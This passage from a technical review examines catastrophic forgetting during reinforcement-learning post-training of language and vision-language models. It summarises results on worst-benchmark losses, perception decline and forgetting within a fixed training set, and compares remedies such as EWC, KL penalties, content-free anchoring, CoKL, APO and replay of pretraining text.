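The average change across the ten benchmarks is +0.4%, which conceals large losses on some of them. To reveal such losses, Kumar and colleagues propose the worst-k curve. They rank the benchmarks from the largest loss to the largest gain, then average the first k. Here the worst-1 value is −40.5%, the worst-2 value is (−40.5 − 13.4)/2 = −27.0%, and the worst-3 value is −21.3%. At k = 10, the value is the ordinary average of +0.4%. A curve that starts low and rises steeply means that the damage is concentrated in a few skills.

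In 20 of the 68 runs that learned their task well enough to compare, at least one benchmark fell by more than 20% even though the average change across benchmarks was better than −5%. These runs used several training methods, including some designed to prevent forgetting.

Taking the worst of ten results exaggerates small losses, because random error alone will lower some scores. The 2B model's original score on the CharXiv reasoning questions has a standard error of 2.8 points, so two tests of an unchanged model could easily differ by 4 points, or 14%. But a 33-point fall in counting is too large to be due to chance, and three Navigation runs with different random seeds had a similar average loss of 41.1%.

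The largest loss under GRPO, 67.4% on CountBenchQA, came from a run in which the 2B model reached 99.8% on MedBookVQA. Scores on all ten benchmarks fell in that run, by an average of 36%, so the damage would have been visible in an ordinary average. The model's reasoning remained fluent and well organized but no longer matched the images. The model described objects that were not there, took shortcuts to an answer or stopped checking its work.

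### Which skills fell

The next table gives the worst result in each setting for GRPO with weight decay, a common option that shrinks the weights slightly at every step. The Navigation run above used weight decay, but the run with the 67.4% loss did not.

| Training task | 2B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | −40.5% (counting) | −1.2% (counting) | −15.0% (documents) |
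| MedBookVQA | −31.4% (counting) | −25.0% (mathematics) | −8.1% (college-level questions) |
| Puzzle | −24.8% (documents) | −25.8% (mathematics) | −28.5% (counting) |

Mathematics scores usually rose, but in two settings the largest drop was on MathVision, so it would have been hard to know in advance which benchmark to monitor.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model forgets less when it already has some skill at the new task, because training can refine that skill instead of building a new one. The 4B model solved 27.6% of the Navigation problems before training, compared with 3.5% for the 2B model. However, the 8B model started at 28.7% and still lost 15% on DocVQA. Across the nine settings, initial skill (measured above the level of guessing) correlated with retention at only 0.395, which could easily arise by chance in such a small sample.

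Text-only models forgot much less. Kumar et al. trained four of them on tasks such as arithmetic and writing search queries. The largest relative drop on any benchmark outside the training task was 7.2%, when a 3B model learned a medical-terminology task and its GSM8K score fell from 46.1% to 42.8%. Shenfeld et al. and Chen et al. also found small losses. Forgetting was worse when the new task contradicted what a model had already learned. One model's GSM8K score fell from 25.5% to 13.8% after training on arithmetic in which the operators had different meanings.

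These experiments don't isolate the effect of penalties, because every reinforcement-learning run included them. The supervised runs show that a vision-language model can lose much of its performance on other tasks without penalties. The 2B model reached almost the same accuracy on MedBookVQA with supervised fine-tuning (95.1%) as with GRPO and weight decay (94.7%). Its CountBenchQA score fell by 78.8% after supervised fine-tuning and by 31.4% after GRPO.

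### Perception in published reasoning models

Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, compared openly available reasoning models with the general-purpose models that their developers had started from. They report declines in perception and faithfulness. They also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B themselves, using only reasoning problems and no KL penalty. These are some of their results, in percent:

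| Model | LISA (outlining objects) | OCRBench v2 (reading text in images) | AI2D (diagrams) | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, original | 65.1 | 39.5 | 67.6 | 61.7 |
| VLAA-Thinker-7B | 63.1 | 40.2 | 75.5 | 63.9 |
| Vision-R1-7B | 47.3 | 24.6 | 0.0 | 61.8 |
| OpenVLThinker-7B | 42.7 | 28.3 | 59.9 | 59.1 |
| Phan and colleagues' reasoning-only run | 57.6 | 38.6 | 75.0 | 65.5 |

Two of the three published models scored much lower than the original at outlining objects and reading text. However, the zero on AI2D, a multiple-choice test, almost certainly comes from a problem with the answer format, because random guessing would score well above zero. Format problems may have lowered some of the other scores too.

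Kumar and colleagues found a clearer case with ScreenSpot, a test of locating an item on a computer screen. After Navigation training, several models reasoned at length instead of answering directly, and some hit the length limit. A model trained with GSPO, a variant of GRPO, lost 22.2 points and hit the limit on 22.1% of its answers, so the limit could explain almost the whole drop. A model trained with GRPO and a KL penalty lost 28.2 points but hit the limit on only 16.8% of its answers, so at least some of its loss must have another cause.

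The reasoning-only run damaged some kinds of perception and improved others. Scores fell on LISA and slightly on OCRBench v2, but rose on the other seven benchmarks, including by 11.6 points on VizWiz, which uses photographs taken by blind people.

One published model, MiMo-VL-7B-RL, stayed close to its starting point on perception tests. Its developers had trained it with rewards for many skills besides mathematics and reasoning, and Phan and colleagues suggest that this variety protected it.

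Neither part of the study isolates the effect of penalizing failures. The published models had different training recipes, some of which taught them to imitate written-out reasoning. The reasoning-only run penalized failures throughout, and the study had no matching run that trained only on successes.

### Learning recent and unfamiliar tasks

GRPO caused little forgetting in the seven-task experiment by Lai and colleagues. Luo, Wang and colleagues argue in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) that the choice of tasks made forgetting look milder than it is. The datasets were two to seven years older than the model, so pretraining may have covered similar material and made the skills easier to keep.

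Luo and colleagues built a benchmark called MRCL from five datasets that appeared between May and October 2025. Three are the Navigation, MedBookVQA and Puzzle tasks that Kumar and colleagues later used, and the other two cover mathematics and financial charts. To check that the tasks were unfamiliar, Luo and colleagues measured how much probability Qwen3-VL-4B assigned to the correct answers before training, which was generally lower than for the tasks in the earlier experiment. They also chose tasks on which the model scored poorly, so that it had plenty to learn.

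When models learned these tasks one after another, both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning caused substantial forgetting. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't inherently prevent forgetting. But a sequence of new tasks mainly tests whether a model keeps recently learned skills, which may be more fragile than skills from pretraining. Comparing the two methods also doesn't isolate the effect of penalizing failed attempts.

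Luo and colleagues attribute the forgetting to changes in the model's behaviour on the old tasks. They argue that KL divergence measured on the new task can show these changes only when the old and new tasks are similar. If so, the relationship Shenfeld and colleagues found between new-task KL divergence and forgetting may not hold for very different tasks.

### Forgetting within a fixed training set

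A model can also forget how to solve problems that are still in its training set. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, trace this to how a model's progress changes its training data. Under GRPO, a problem affects the weights only when some attempts succeed and others fail. As the model improves, easy problems stop contributing and harder ones start to, even if the training set stays the same. The model's solutions to each problem also change.

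For each problem, the attained gain is the rise from the model's initial success rate to its best, and the unrecovered loss is the drop from its best to its final rate. If a model solves a problem 20% of the time at first, 80% at its best and 50% at the end, the attained gain is 60 points and the unrecovered loss is 30 points. Ordinary accuracy shows only the net improvement of 30 points.

Chance can make the loss look larger than it is, because the best of several noisy scores is usually inflated by luck. Shen and colleagues correct for this by using half the sampled attempts to choose the best checkpoint and the other half to score it.

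To test whether the order of the data matters, they saved every attempt that received a positive advantage during a GRPO run. They then returned to the starting model and used supervised fine-tuning to train two copies on these successes, with one pass through the data. One copy saw them in their original order and the other in random order. The table gives the unrecovered loss of each copy, in percentage points, beside the loss from full reinforcement learning:

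| Task and model | Successes, shuffled | Successes, original order | Full reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B | 7.2 | 9.5 | 5.7 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B | 3.6 | 7.9 | 9.6 |
| Mathematics, Llama3.2-3B | 4.4 | 7.3 | 7.7 |
| Programming, Qwen2.5-3B | 2.9 | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| Programming, Llama3.2-3B | 4.3 | 12.4 | 9.1 |
| Programming, Qwen3-1.7B | 2.8 | 7.3 | 7.9 |

The original order caused more forgetting than the shuffled order in all six settings. The two copies used the same attempts and training settings, so the order must explain the difference. Neither copy received any penalties, so this kind of forgetting can happen without penalties.

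Shen and colleagues then repeated the experiment with successes from problems that the model had solved on every attempt, which GRPO would have ignored. The original order again caused more forgetting in every setting, so mastered problems dropping out of training can't be the only cause.

Comparing the supervised results with full reinforcement learning is less informative. For Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, the unrecovered loss was 7.9 points with successes in their original order and 9.6 with full reinforcement learning. The extra 1.7 points might seem to measure the effect of penalties, but the two runs differed in several other ways:

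- The supervised run used a learning rate ten times as high.
- It used batches of 256 successful attempts, while the reinforcement-learning run used 64 problems with eight attempts each.
- It trained on attempts that the GRPO model had written, so its data were not on-policy.
- It gave every success the same weight, whereas GRPO gives more weight to successes on problems the model rarely solves.

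In two of the six settings, training on successes alone caused more forgetting than full reinforcement learning did. If the gap between the two methods measured the effect of penalties, penalties would have reduced forgetting in those two settings and increased it in the other four.

Another experiment by Shen and colleagues comes closer to varying the penalties. They compared each attempt with the average of the last 64 or 128 rewards for the same problem instead of its group's average. If the model had solved a problem before but now failed every time, all of its failures received a penalty that ordinary GRPO would not apply. On programming, this raised pass@1 and preserved more of the model's pass@64 than ordinary GRPO did, so the additional penalties caused no obvious harm. However, the change also reinforced some successes that ordinary GRPO would not reinforce, because a group of all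 successes now received a positive advantage if the model had failed that problem before, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

### Mastered problems that the model later fails

In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the same kind of loss in problems that a model seemed to have mastered. They count a problem as mastered when every attempt in its group succeeds. Problems enter and leave the set of mastered problems over time, which they call correct-set turnover. If 100 problems are mastered at one point and 80 of those are still mastered later, the retention rate is 80%, regardless of how many new problems the model has mastered.

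Researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct with GRPO and found that its validation accuracy levelled off after about 100 steps, while the number of problems it had once solved but now got wrong kept rising. In a separate run that returned to problems the model had mastered, 269 of 1,275 reviews (21%) included at least one failure.

These figures probably overstate forgetting. Suppose the model always has a 97% chance of solving a problem. It will succeed on all eight attempts about 78% of the time, so the problem will often count as mastered. The next eight attempts will include at least one failure about 22% of the time, even though the model's ability hasn't changed. The number of problems the model once solved but now gets wrong can also grow by chance, because each new test gives it another opportunity to solve a problem at least once.

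Qin and colleagues provide better evidence from a controlled comparison. They started both groups of runs from the same checkpoint and returned to mastered problems either immediately or after a delay of 5 to 40 steps. Longer delays produced larger gaps in retention between the groups. Chance failures affect both groups, so they can't easily explain this trend, but some of the gap may come from the extra practice that the immediate group received.

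The study doesn't separate the effect of penalties from that of rewards. A mastered problem receives neither, so the damage must come from updates for other problems, which include both. Penalties could therefore contribute to this kind of forgetting, although they also help reverse it once the model starts to fail a mastered problem.

### When extra attempts stop helping

In one run, Shen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on addition puzzles in which letters stand for digits. Its pass@1 rose from 0.4% to 31.8%, but its pass@64 was also 31.8%, which means that over 64 attempts the model solved each test puzzle either every time or never. Learning largely stopped within 150 steps because almost no training puzzles still produced both successes and failures.

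*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) gives a simple model of this process, in which training changes the success rate to either 0 or 1 on a fraction λ of tasks, chosen without regard to their original success rates, and leaves the other tasks unchanged. Repeated attempts no longer help on the changed tasks, so the average benefit of making K attempts instead of one falls to exactly 1 − λ times its original value.

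For example, suppose a model solves each task on 25% of attempts, which gives a pass@1 of 0.25 and a pass@8 of 0.90. Training makes it always solve 40% of the tasks and never solve another 20%, and leaves the rest unchanged, so λ is 0.6. Its pass@1 doubles to 0.50, but its pass@8 falls to 0.76. The gain from making eight attempts instead of one falls from 0.65 to 0.26, a loss of 60%.

The benefit from repeated attempts can shrink without any forgetting. If training had made the model always solve all 60% of the altered tasks, the benefit would have fallen by the same amount, but pass@8 would have risen to 0.96. The loss comes from tasks that the model could sometimes solve before and now never solves.

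The theorem applies no matter how the success rates reached 0 or 1, so it doesn't isolate the effect of penalties either. But in experiments by Zhu and colleagues, training only on successes lowered a model's pass@256 on MATH, while training only on failures did not, so in that case rewards did more than penalties to eliminate rarer solutions.

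## Anchoring the model to its earlier weights or outputs

According to the curvature account of forgetting, a model loses an old skill when training moves its weights in directions that skill is sensitive to. One remedy is anchoring, which adds a penalty to the training loss when the model's weights or outputs move away from those of an earlier version.

### Elastic weight consolidation

James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC) in 2017. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value like a spring, with stiffer springs on more important weights. The method has three steps:

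1. Save the weights θ* that the model has after learning the old task.
2. Run the model on examples of the old task. For each example, calculate the gradient of the output's log-probability with respect to every weight, and square it. The average of these squares for weight i is its importance, F_i.
3. Train on the new task with an added penalty of (λ/2) Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)², where λ sets the overall strength.

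A large F_i means a small change in the weight would change the model's outputs a lot. These averages form the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. The full matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, which is far too many for a large network, so EWC uses only the diagonal and ignores interactions between weights.

The two-weight model from the discussion of curvature shows why importance matters. Its old loss is 5a² + 0.05b², and both weights start at zero. Suppose the importance estimates match the curvatures, 10 for a and 0.1 for b, and the new task's loss is ½(a − 1)² + ½(b − 1)², so the new task pulls both weights toward 1 equally. With λ = 1, each weight settles at 1/(1 + F_i):

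| Penalty | a | b | Old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.05 | 0 |
| Same importance (5.05) for both | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| EWC | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.42 |

EWC does better on both tasks than a uniform penalty with the same total strength, because it leaves b almost free to change for the new task. But the loss on the new task is still 0.42, nearly all of it from a. EWC can't avoid this loss when both tasks depend on the same weight.

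In the original experiments, a network learned a series of digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels shuffled differently. It stayed accurate on the earlier tasks when trained with EWC but forgot them under ordinary training. A penalty applied equally to all weights kept it from learning the later tasks well. Kirkpatrick and colleagues also trained a reinforcement-learning agent on ten Atari games. It learned several with EWC and at most one without it. Even with EWC, it did not perform as well as ten separate agents that each learned a single game.

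Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Fishers for Free?* that calculating the importances for a language model takes about as much computation as training on a few hundred or a few thousand examples. But the calculation needs a separate gradient for each example, which most software handles inefficiently, and data that developers often don't release with a model. The researchers found that the running average of squared gradients that optimizers such as Adam already keep works about as well as this calculation in six settings.

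### How a KL penalty relates to EWC

A KL penalty anchors the model's outputs instead of its weights. It adds to the loss β times the KL divergence between the current model and a frozen reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. For small changes to the weights, this is the same kind of penalty as EWC's.

Let p₀ be the reference model's distribution, p the current model's, and Δ the change in the weights. The divergence Σ p₀ log(p₀/p) is zero when Δ is zero. Its slope there is −Σ p₀ ∇log p = −Σ ∇p, which is also zero because probabilities always add up to one. The leading term is therefore quadratic:

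KL divergence ≈ ½ Δᵀ F Δ, where F = Σ p₀ (∇log p)(∇log p)ᵀ

F is the full Fisher matrix, and keeping only its diagonal gives EWC's penalty. Kumar and colleagues prove this equivalence and use it to treat both methods as variants of one approach.

A model with one weight z and two possible tokens shows how far the approximation holds. If the first token has probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the Fisher information is p(1 − p).

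| Change in p | Fisher estimate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.55 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 0.99 to 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.64 |

The equivalence also requires both penalties to use the same inputs, which they rarely do. EWC estimates each weight's importance from old data, whereas reinforcement learning usually measures KL divergence on the new task's prompts. For example, a KL penalty on algebra prompts protects translation only indirectly, through shared weights, and it directly limits the changes that the algebra rewards produce.

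That resistance can lower performance. In *Anchored Policy Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained three models on mathematics with and without a KL penalty. The penalty lowered each model's average pass@1 on five benchmarks by 3 to 5 points. In the experiment by Lai and colleagues, however, removing the penalty destabilized training and lowered one perception score.

### Why a frozen Fisher estimate goes stale

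EWC calculates the importance of each weight once, before the new training begins. In the last row of the table, the Fisher information rises from 0.0099 to 0.25 as the weight moves, so the weight becomes 25 times as important. An estimate that uses the starting value throughout is less than a sixth of the true divergence.

Kumar and colleagues found that the quadratic approximation became unreliable within about 120 steps in one run. The weights had moved a distance of 0.21 after 60 steps, 0.41 after 120 and 0.65 after 600. But the frozen estimate was only 3% to 6% below the exact penalty throughout the run. They calculated this estimate from their own measure of output change, not from EWC's Fisher information. They expect EWC's estimate to be at least as inaccurate but did not test it.

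In the comparison, when a 4-billion-parameter model learned MedBookVQA with EWC, its document-reading score (DocVQA) fell from 64.4 to 3.8. Staleness may not explain this drop, because an error of about 5% seems too small to cause it. Other possible causes are that EWC ignores interactions between weights, or that the examples used to estimate importance did not cover the skills that got worse.

### Anchoring on random text

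Both EWC on old data and a KL penalty on old prompts require someone to choose which skills to protect. That is difficult when nobody knows which skills training will damage. Kumar and colleagues avoid the choice by anchoring the model's outputs on meaningless text, a method they call content-free anchoring (CFA):

1. Generate 1,280 sequences of 2,048 tokens, drawing every token at random from the whole vocabulary.
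2. Run the original model on them once. At each position, store the average embedding of its predicted next token, weighted by probability. (A token's embedding is the vector that represents it inside the model.)
3. At every training step, run the current model on a few of the sequences and penalize the squared distance between its average embeddings and the stored ones.

The calculation is exact at every step, so it doesn't rely on a fixed curvature estimate that could become outdated during training. It added about 11% to the time per training step, compared with 37% for an ordinary KL penalty.

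A penalty based on the distance between average embeddings is small when probability moves between similar words. Suppose "car", "automobile" and "banana" have one-dimensional embeddings of 1.0, 1.1 and −1.0, and the original model gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Moving 0.5 of probability from "car" to "automobile" shifts the average embedding by 0.05, for a penalty of 0.0025. Moving the same amount to "banana" shifts it by 1.0, for a penalty of 1. The KL divergence is 0.61 in both cases.

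CFA also gives more weight to positions where the original model split most of its probability among a few tokens. It gives little weight to positions where the model put nearly all its probability on one token or spread it thinly over many.

Anchoring a model's outputs on random text can protect real skills because both depend on the same weights. In the two-weight model, suppose the penalty on random text is a² + b². The old loss, 5a² + 0.05b², is never more than five times the penalty, so keeping the penalty below 0.01 keeps the old loss below 0.05. If the outputs on random text depended only on b, the penalty would not protect against changes in a. Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this bound. In their version, how well the anchors protect a skill is determined by the largest ratio of old loss to penalty over the directions in which training moves the weights. The theory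 does not determine how large that ratio is in a real language model.

They first tried the idea on the small clothing classifier whose accuracy had fallen from 88.7% to 16.7% when it learned digits. Anchoring on random inputs kept its accuracy at 86.4%, almost as high as with real pictures of clothing (86.6%). Penalizing how far the weights moved, regardless of their importance, kept it at only 18.1%.

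### How well it protected other skills

The main comparison used the three vision-language models and three training tasks from the earlier audit of whole training runs, which makes nine settings. Kumar and colleagues excluded any run that learned much less of its task than the reinforcement-learning baselines typically did. This table gives each method's largest loss on any of the ten benchmarks in any setting:

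| Method | Worst relative loss |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 100.0% |
| GSPO with EWC | 94.1% |
| GRPO | 67.4% |
| CPO (penalizes weight movement) | 64.7% |
| GSPO | 53.2% |
| GRPO with weight decay | 40.5% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 36.0% |
| GSPO anchored on real data | 20.2% |
| GSPO with CFA | 9.1% |

CFA's worst loss ranged from 0.1% to 9.1% across the nine settings, while every baseline lost at least 36% on some benchmark. The gap was sometimes smaller, as when the 4B model learned Puzzle and the KL penalty limited the worst loss to 7.8%, compared with 5.5% for CFA. But no baseline limited losses reliably, and nobody could have known in advance which one would work in a given setting.

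CFA interfered little with learning. Its accuracy on the training task was higher than that of GSPO alone in five of the nine settings and at most two points lower in the other four. EWC sometimes interfered much more. When the 2B model learned Navigation, EWC preserved its ability to count objects, but the model reached only 51.1% on Navigation, compared with 78.7% for GSPO alone. Averaging the trained and original weights after training was also a poor compromise. A mixture with 60% of the weight on the trained model reached 71.5% on Navigation and still lost about 10% on its worst benchmark.

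Most results came from a single run per setting. Three runs of the 2B model on Navigation gave similar results: the worst loss averaged 3.8% for CFA and 23.6% for the next-best baseline.

Further tests on the same model and task help separate the effect of the random text from that of the new distance measure. All of these runs used GSPO:

| Penalty on random text | Worst relative loss | Navigation accuracy |
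|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9% | 78.7% |
| KL divergence | 14.5% | 84.2% |
| KL divergence, weighted toward undecided positions | 5.8% | 91.9% |
| Embedding distance | 11.6% | 88.1% |
| Embedding distance, weighted (CFA) | 3.5% | 87.0% |

Even ordinary KL divergence roughly halved the worst loss when measured on random text. Weighting the positions helped more than changing the distance measure. The difference between the two weighted versions is small compared with the uncertainty in individual scores, and the KL version learned the new task better.

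Random text works only if there is enough of it. With 320 random sequences, the worst loss was 14.6%, compared with 9.3% for 320 real examples. With 1,280 of each, the worst loss was 3.5% for random text and 14.1% for real examples.

CFA restrains all changes in the model's outputs, whatever causes them. Kumar and colleagues also added it to supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't penalize failed attempts. When the 2B model learned MedBookVQA, its score for counting objects fell from 82.5 to 66.9 with CFA and to 17.5 without it. Its accuracy on the new task was 92.5% with CFA and 95.1% without it. (They give the worst loss with CFA as 9.1%, but these scores imply 18.9%.) Because CFA reduces forgetting even without penalties, its success in reinforcement learning is not evidence that penalties caused the forgetting there.

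### Skills close to the training task

Kumar and colleagues divide the damage from training into two parts. Collateral drift is movement that the new task doesn't need, from causes such as noisy updates and weight decay. Anchoring on random text can remove it without making the new task harder to learn. Interference is harm to another skill from changes needed for the new task. To reduce it, a method must either use information about the skill at risk to find another way to learn the task, or make the model learn less.

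Random text carries no such information, so anchoring on it gives the least protection to skills close to the training task. In the earlier example of arithmetic with redefined operators, the new definitions conflict with ordinary arithmetic. Anchoring on random text cannot separate the changes the new task requires from the ones that do the damage.

Anchoring on real data can also work better than CFA for skills that the data represents. On OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, the model lost 7.4% after Navigation training with CFA, but only 0.9% with anchoring on real data, which included documents. CFA's random sequences contain only text and never pass through the part of the model that processes images, so they can't limit changes there.

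CFA's results on unrelated benchmarks give little reason to expect it to protect the model's ability to produce sound steps and correct answers on the training prompts, because that ability is so close to the training task.

### Anchoring only the correct answers

A KL penalty discourages every change in a model's answers, including a shift from wrong answers to right ones. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the divergence of the original model from the current one into three parts: the change in the total probability of a correct answer, the change in how that probability is divided among the correct answers, and the same kind of change among the wrong answers. Its method, correctness-conditioned KL (CoKL), penalizes only the second part.

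Take the earlier example of a model that gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 and a wrong answer 0.6:

| Probabilities after training | Full KL divergence | CoKL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.72, 0.24 and 0.04 | 1.27 | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.01 and 0.04 | 1.51 | 0.59 |

Both trained models are right 96% of the time. The full divergence penalizes both heavily, mostly for becoming more accurate, while CoKL penalizes only the model that has nearly stopped giving one of the correct answers.

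A full KL penalty can also limit the accuracy that training aims for. Suppose the original model succeeds with probability q, rewards are 0 or 1, and the penalty is the usual one, β times the KL divergence of the current model from the original. The model that maximizes reward minus penalty then has a success rate with log-odds of ln(q/(1 − q)) + 1/β. If q is 0.2, that rate is about 40% when β is 1 but 99.98% when β is 0.1. The limit is negligible at the coefficients of 0.001 to 0.01 that Kumar and colleagues tried. The formula assumes that the penalty and the rewards apply to the same prompts.

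CoKL protects an old task while the model learns a new one. Before training, the original model answers prompts from the old task, and a checker keeps the correct answers. During training, CoKL makes these stored answers more likely and makes the current model's own correct answers to the same prompts less likely. These two effects cancel on average if the model's mix of correct answers hasn't changed. The method needs old prompts, a way to check answers and extra generation at every training step.

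The researchers trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics and then on general conversation. Each cell in the next table gives a mathematics score, then a conversation score. A mathematics score of 100 means the model kept all of its earlier performance, and 0 means it lost as much as it did with unpenalized GRPO. A conversation score of 100 means the model improved as much as it did with unpenalized GRPO.

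| Penalty | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full KL, current model to original | 68.4 / 85.2 | 26.4 / 101.8 | −340.1 / 78.3 |
| Full KL, original model to current | 70.9 / 92.6 | 72.9 / 98.1 | 45.3 / 101.7 |
| Training on stored correct answers | 73.6 / 94.7 | 73.3 / 98.4 | 43.1 / 103.7 |
| CoKL | 72.4 / 100.5 | 75.1 / 101.5 | 45.8 / 104.0 |

CoKL had the best combined score at every size, but most of its advantage was in learning conversation. It preserved only slightly more mathematical ability than the full penalty from the original model to the current one, and for the smallest model it preserved less than simple training on stored answers. Even with CoKL, the 4B model lost more than half as much mathematical ability as usual. Removing the stored answers from CoKL's loss function cut the 1.7B model's mathematics score from 75.1 to 3.9, so nearly all of the protection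 came from those answers.

CoKL doesn't target penalties either. It leaves the negative updates for conversation unchanged and counteracts the effects of both penalties and rewards on mathematics. In a separate simulation with many correct answers per problem, CoKL preserved more of the rarer ones than other methods at similar accuracy. That simulation used the exact expected reward, for which rewarding successes and penalizing failures are equivalent, so the rarer answers could disappear without penalties playing any special role.

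### Restoring alternatives after a penalty

Wang and colleagues designed Anchored Policy Optimization (APO) to target a problem with penalties called the squeezing effect, in which most of the probability taken from a penalized token goes to the model's most likely token. They argue that rewards first suppress valid alternatives and that penalties then fail to restore them. The model stops sampling those alternatives, so later rewards can't make them more likely again.

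APO leaves rewards unchanged. For a token with a negative advantage, ordinary GRPO lowers the ratio r of its current probability to its probability at sampling. APO instead lowers:

1.05 r − 0.1 × P/P_ref

P is the total probability that the current model gives to the original model's eight most likely tokens at that point, excluding the penalized one, and P_ref is the original model's total for the same tokens. Lowering this expression makes the penalized token less likely and the group of alternatives more likely. The choice of eight came from a test on 1,000 mathematics problems, in which the next token of the written solution was the original model's most likely token 83.8% of the time and among its top eight 97.5% of the time.

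However, APO does not reverse the squeezing effect among those alternatives. The added term raises each one's logit in proportion to its current probability, so a token with a probability of 0.60 gets 12 times the increase of a token with 0.05. Wang and colleagues regard this as useful because it preserves the ranking of the candidates. APO mainly stops probability from moving to tokens that were unlikely under the original model, a problem closer to the scattering that Shi and colleagues described than to squeezing.

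They trained three models on mathematics. Each cell gives average pass@1, then pass@k, over five benchmarks, with 256 attempts per problem on three of them and 16 on the other two:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 / 71.9 | 27.7 / 77.0 | 18.8 / 55.1 |
| GRPO | 42.7 / 70.6 | 48.7 / 76.6 | 25.1 / 43.8 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 37.8 / 72.9 | 44.5 / 75.1 | 22.0 / 47.0 |
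| APO | 43.6 / 73.4 | 50.7 / 78.1 | 25.5 / 47.1 |

APO scored higher than GRPO on both measures for all three models, so it did not visibly impair learning. But it recovered only 3.3 of the 11.3 points of pass@k that Llama lost under GRPO. Several of the differences are small, and two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each.

In another test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, removing the term that raises the alternatives gave an average pass@1 of 48.9%, close to GRPO's 48.7%, so the improvement depended on that term and not on the slightly stronger penalty. In a second test on the same model, applying an ordinary KL penalty only to failed attempts gave 46.8%, better than applying it to every attempt but worse than using none, so anchoring only the failures was not enough and the kind of anchor also mattered.

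These results suggest that penalties can do less harm to correct answers when training also controls where the probability taken from failed attempts goes. They aren't evidence about unrelated capabilities, because all five benchmarks test mathematics.

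## Replaying earlier data and past successes

Replay keeps some earlier material in the training data so that later updates preserve what the model learned from it. It is related to the theory of complementary learning systems. Replaying general data, such as pretraining text, can protect unrelated capabilities, and replaying the model's own past successes can do the same for its skill at the rewarded task.

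### Pretraining text in InstructGPT

An early example comes from OpenAI. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that they trained to follow instructions. People ranked the model's answers, a second model learned to predict the rankings, and PPO trained GPT-3 to earn higher predicted scores. This made GPT-3 worse at several standard tests, including translation. They reduced the losses by adding a third term to the training objective:

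average of [reward − β × log(p/p₀)] + γ × average log-probability of pretraining text

The β term is a KL penalty, where p₀ is the model before reinforcement learning. The γ term is the original pretraining objective, with γ set to 27.8. These are the scores of the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, when the prompt included worked examples:

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
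|---|---|---|---|---|
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Replaying pretraining text during PPO reversed about three quarters of the drop in translation performance and all of the drop on SQuADv2. It helped less on DROP when the prompt contained no worked examples, raising the score from 13.1 with PPO alone to 15.2, still well below GPT-3's 27.5.

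The table doesn't show whether penalties caused the losses, because every PPO run included them. Supervised fine-tuning, which has no penalties, also lowered the translation score by almost five points. The PPO runs started from slightly different supervised models, so subtracting one column from another doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning either.

A stronger KL penalty was not a good substitute for pretraining text. When Ouyang and colleagues raised the penalty's coefficient, β, to 100 times its usual value in a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the reward fell sharply and scores on SQuADv2 and DROP still did not fully recover. Both scores recovered fully with enough pretraining text. The KL penalty applied only to customers' prompts, whereas the pretraining text covered a wide range of skills.

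Replay also had drawbacks. Training used eight pretraining examples for every reinforcement-learning attempt, which doubled the training time. With four, the loss on pretraining text often rose during training. Replay may also have restored some behaviour that the training was meant to remove. On a version of TruthfulQA where the model was instructed to say "I have no comment" unless it was certain, 94.4% of answers were true with PPO alone, but only 61.0% when pretraining text was added. With a plainer prompt, the difference was much smaller (75.5% against 71.2%).

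### Replaying selected tasks

Phan and colleagues replayed two datasets while training Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reason. For RefCOCO, in which the model draws a box around an object that matches a description, they used GRPO and rewarded boxes that overlapped well with the correct one. For a collection of images containing text, they used supervised fine-tuning.

Their method, RECAP, adjusts the weight of each training objective as training proceeds. For each objective, it calculates:

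- c, the average loss over the previous ten steps divided by the average over the latest ten
- i, the variability of the loss over all twenty steps divided by the sum of the two averages

The weight is proportional to exp((c + i)/5), scaled so that the weights average 1. An objective that has levelled off, such as the reward for correct formatting, has a c near 1 and an i near 0. Late in training, the accuracy reward fluctuated the most, with an i of about 0.3. If c + i is 1.0 for four objectives and 1.3 for accuracy, the four each get a weight of 0.99 and accuracy gets 1.05, so the adjustment is slight.

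The formula also doesn't give more weight to skills that the model is losing. Suppose the loss on an old task is 0.5 for ten steps, then 0.6 for the next ten. Then c is 0.83 and i is 0.07, for a total of 0.90. Although its loss has just risen, the objective gets slightly less weight than one whose loss is stable.

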